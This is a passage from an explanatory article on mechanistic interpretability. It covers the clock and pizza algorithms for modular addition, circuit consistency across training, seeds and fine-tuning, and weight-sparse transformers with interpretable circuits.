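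### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed later in 2023 that the same task can lead to a different algorithm. They called the procedure above the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles:

½ (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The average lies halfway between the two angles, so doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their average is at 210 degrees, which doubles to 420, or 60 after a full turn, which is the position of 2. But 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. A pizza network therefore gives weak logits when a and b are nearly opposite at some frequency, and must rely on its other frequencies. A clock network does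 not have this weakness, so researchers can use the logits to tell which algorithm a network uses.

Attention largely determined which algorithm the networks learned. A head can multiply, because attention weights that depend on one number can scale a vector that depends on the other. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention weights equal, the heads could only average, and the networks learned the pizza algorithm. Small changes in the settings or the starting weights could also change the algorithm, and some networks ran several procedures in parallel. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), which studies more complicated modular formulas, assumes the trigonometric algorithm because its transformer has attention.

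Whether these are two algorithms or one depends on how abstractly one describes them. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that both are versions of one procedure, in which a network combines several pieces of periodic information about the answer and outputs the number that fits them all.

### Reordering objects

Modular addition is an example of a group operation. Another is reordering: doing one reordering of five objects after another gives a third reordering, and every reordering can be undone. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used such groups to test the universality hypothesis. They replaced the angles with a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b and scores each possible answer c by

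tr( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹) )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. The score is largest when c = ab. If the matrices are rotations of a circle, it equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock algorithm again.

Every group has a fixed list of basic representations. The same algorithm recurred across runs, and the networks always used some representations from this list, but which ones they learned, and in what order, varied. For modular addition, the choice of representations corresponds to the choice of frequencies.

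Stander and colleagues disputed the algorithm in 2024, arguing that networks trained on reorderings track where particular objects go, without multiplying matrices. If the first reordering moves an object to place 3, and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, the object ends up in place 5, wherever the others go. Enough facts like this identify the answer. They also argued that the earlier evidence was compatible with their account. Later that year, Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. They used their own explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, with less computation than checking every input. The bound was good for many of their networks, but not all. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations.

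Evidence can therefore recur across seeds and still support the wrong algorithm every time. If this can happen in a network with one hidden layer, similar patching results in two language models are weak evidence that the models work the same way.

### Heads that swap roles during training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens, they ran EAP-IG on four tasks, including IOI and greater-than, and kept the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

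The same kinds of head appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the improvement on IOI. But individual heads did not keep their roles. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer started. The model could still do both tasks.

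To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit of the fully trained 160-million-parameter model by hand. They then used path patching to measure each of its three steps at earlier checkpoints. For the step from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, for example, the score was

effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads / effect of ablating all heads that come before the name movers

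with both effects measured through the name movers. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the logits. They did not change sharply when heads swapped roles, and they were also high in the larger models.

Some details differed between models. The negative name movers (a kind of copy suppression head) lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small, but copy suppression heads in Pythia help with the task because they mostly lower the score of the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads, but the larger models did. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

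The circuits' members changed less between checkpoints in larger models. In all the models, though, some of the change may come from the search method, since Bayat Makou and colleagues got different circuits from repeated searches of the same model. The role swaps are better evidence of real change because they rest on tests of what each head does. Steady roles would not guarantee that a model uses the same components for every example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that reuse of components across examples declined during most of OLMo-2-1B's pretraining.

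### Starting again from another seed

Testing the effect of retraining requires separate training runs, because checkpoints from one run share a history. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-style models from scratch in 26 configurations. They used 50 seeds for each configuration with two to eight layers and five seeds for each with GPT-2 small's design. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention weights on 100 prompts, then averaged this best cosine similarity over the runs.

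In one eight-layer model, the average agreement score was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The last layers were more stable than the middle ones. Unrelated heads would also score above zero, because attention weights are never negative and the method keeps the best of eight candidates, so 0.70 may overstate the agreement. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through the network. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit are in that range.

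In the deeper models, heads were clearly more alike across seeds when trained with AdamW than with Adam, although the models predicted text about equally well. Both optimisers are standard procedures for updating weights, but AdamW also shrinks the weights a little at each step. Bali and colleagues also found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew longer.

They measured attention patterns, not circuits, so we can't tell from their results whether a retrained model would do IOI differently. Two heads can attend to the same tokens but copy different information from them, and models can implement the same algorithm with different attention patterns.

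Trott examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine seeds per size. The timing of their formation was very consistent. They appeared after about 2 billion tokens, and their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Trott did not test whether the models depend on these heads.

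Two runs may also represent the same information in different directions of the residual stream. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on one seed of Pythia-70M and applied it to another. The reconstruction was worse than simply predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted the rotation R that best aligns the two runs,

R = argmin ‖X₂R − X₁‖

where matching rows of X₁ and X₂ hold the two runs' activations on the same token. With the second run's activations rotated in this way, the share of variance that the SAE explained came within 0.025 of what an SAE can explain in its own run. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

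This suggests that comparing raw directions can make two runs look far more different than they are, but it does not show that the runs have the same circuits. In small bracket-matching networks, McCann used the effects of components in one run to predict their effects in the others. Even after matching up the networks' parts, McCann found a correlation of only 0.52–0.69 between the predicted and actual effects.

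Other comparisons between seeds are less detailed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale structure in four seeds of a small language model, along with some unexplained differences. In the 2026 talk *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, researchers reported that the outputs of 1.7-billion-parameter models with different seeds or data became more similar as training went on. However, networks can produce similar outputs with different circuits, as the clock and pizza networks show.

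Models from different families can rely on different kinds of attention head for the same task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared IOI in models with about a billion parameters. Removing the previous-token heads lowered performance by 82 percentage points in Pythia but raised it by 6 points in OLMo. OLMo relied on late heads that attend to the repeated name and directly lower that name's score. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend like name movers raised performance by 7 points.

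That last result seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name movers are important in Pythia models, possibly because they required each head to have a causal effect as well as the right behaviour. Selecting heads by their attention patterns can include some that contribute little. Other heads may also have compensated for the loss.

### Strengthening, masking and rewiring

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has circuits, so the same components can recur. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B and several fine-tuned versions keep track of which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were better at this than the original, but all the versions used mostly the same circuit. The original model's circuit, run alone with a fine-tuned model's weights, did better than the whole original model. The researchers also patched activations from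 the fine-tuned models into the original, and traced the gain mainly to better handling of position information that the circuit already used. McCann's results suggest that patching activations between independently trained models would fail without a rotation.

Fine-tuning can also hide a mechanism. Jain and colleagues (2024) studied small networks whose abilities they knew in advance, including some networks compiled with Tracr. When fine-tuning seemed to remove an ability, it had usually only added a "wrapper", a small change that stopped the ability from affecting the output. A little more training on a related task brought the ability back. Guo and colleagues saw something similar when language models relearned supposedly forgotten facts about athletes.

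Chhabra and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning changes the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Fine-tuning on ordinary IOI prompts strengthened the existing mechanism. Fine-tuning on corrupted data changed particular parts of the circuit, and retraining on clean data then restored the original mechanism.

Xu Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies had found little change because the original models could already do the tasks, so they chose mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning greatly improved performance. The circuits before and after fine-tuning had mostly the same nodes, but many of the edges were different, which is some evidence of rewiring. The best control would be to repeat the search at each checkpoint and check whether the circuits differ more between checkpoints than between searches of the same checkpoint.

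These results are compatible if fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to what the model already has. It would strengthen useful circuits, block unwanted ones, and connect existing components in new ways when the model lacks a circuit for the task. A circuit found before fine-tuning would then be a good guide to where to look afterwards, but its edges would need testing again.

### Training networks to have small circuits

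Researchers can also change the training so that circuits are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and gradually reduced the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many dimensions.

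They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over the training text. The nodes were very small, such as a single neuron or one dimension of a head's keys. Circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models (with mostly non-zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from a sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task.

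The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, where it selects the matching mark.

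A circuit for closing lists has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It determines whether the model outputs "]" or "]]" by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, then checking whether the average is above a threshold. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore close a long nested list with "]" instead of "]]", and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a good faithfulness score, because the circuit predicted errors on inputs that weren't used to find it.

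Other circuits were less clear. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain how a model tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and they hand-picked the circuits they studied because they seemed simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. They also say that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that sparse models still used different circuits for different prompt templates, so sparsity doesn't guarantee one circuit per task.

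Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They do not expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

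They suggest two ways to learn about dense models anyway. One is to scale sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in larger dense models, which would work only if some form of universality holds. The other is to train a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

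A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studies individual weights rather than circuits. A weight can play different roles in many circuits, so knowing what it does in one task may not explain what it does elsewhere. The researchers examined OpenAI's sparse model for code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. They could individually explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the dense ones.
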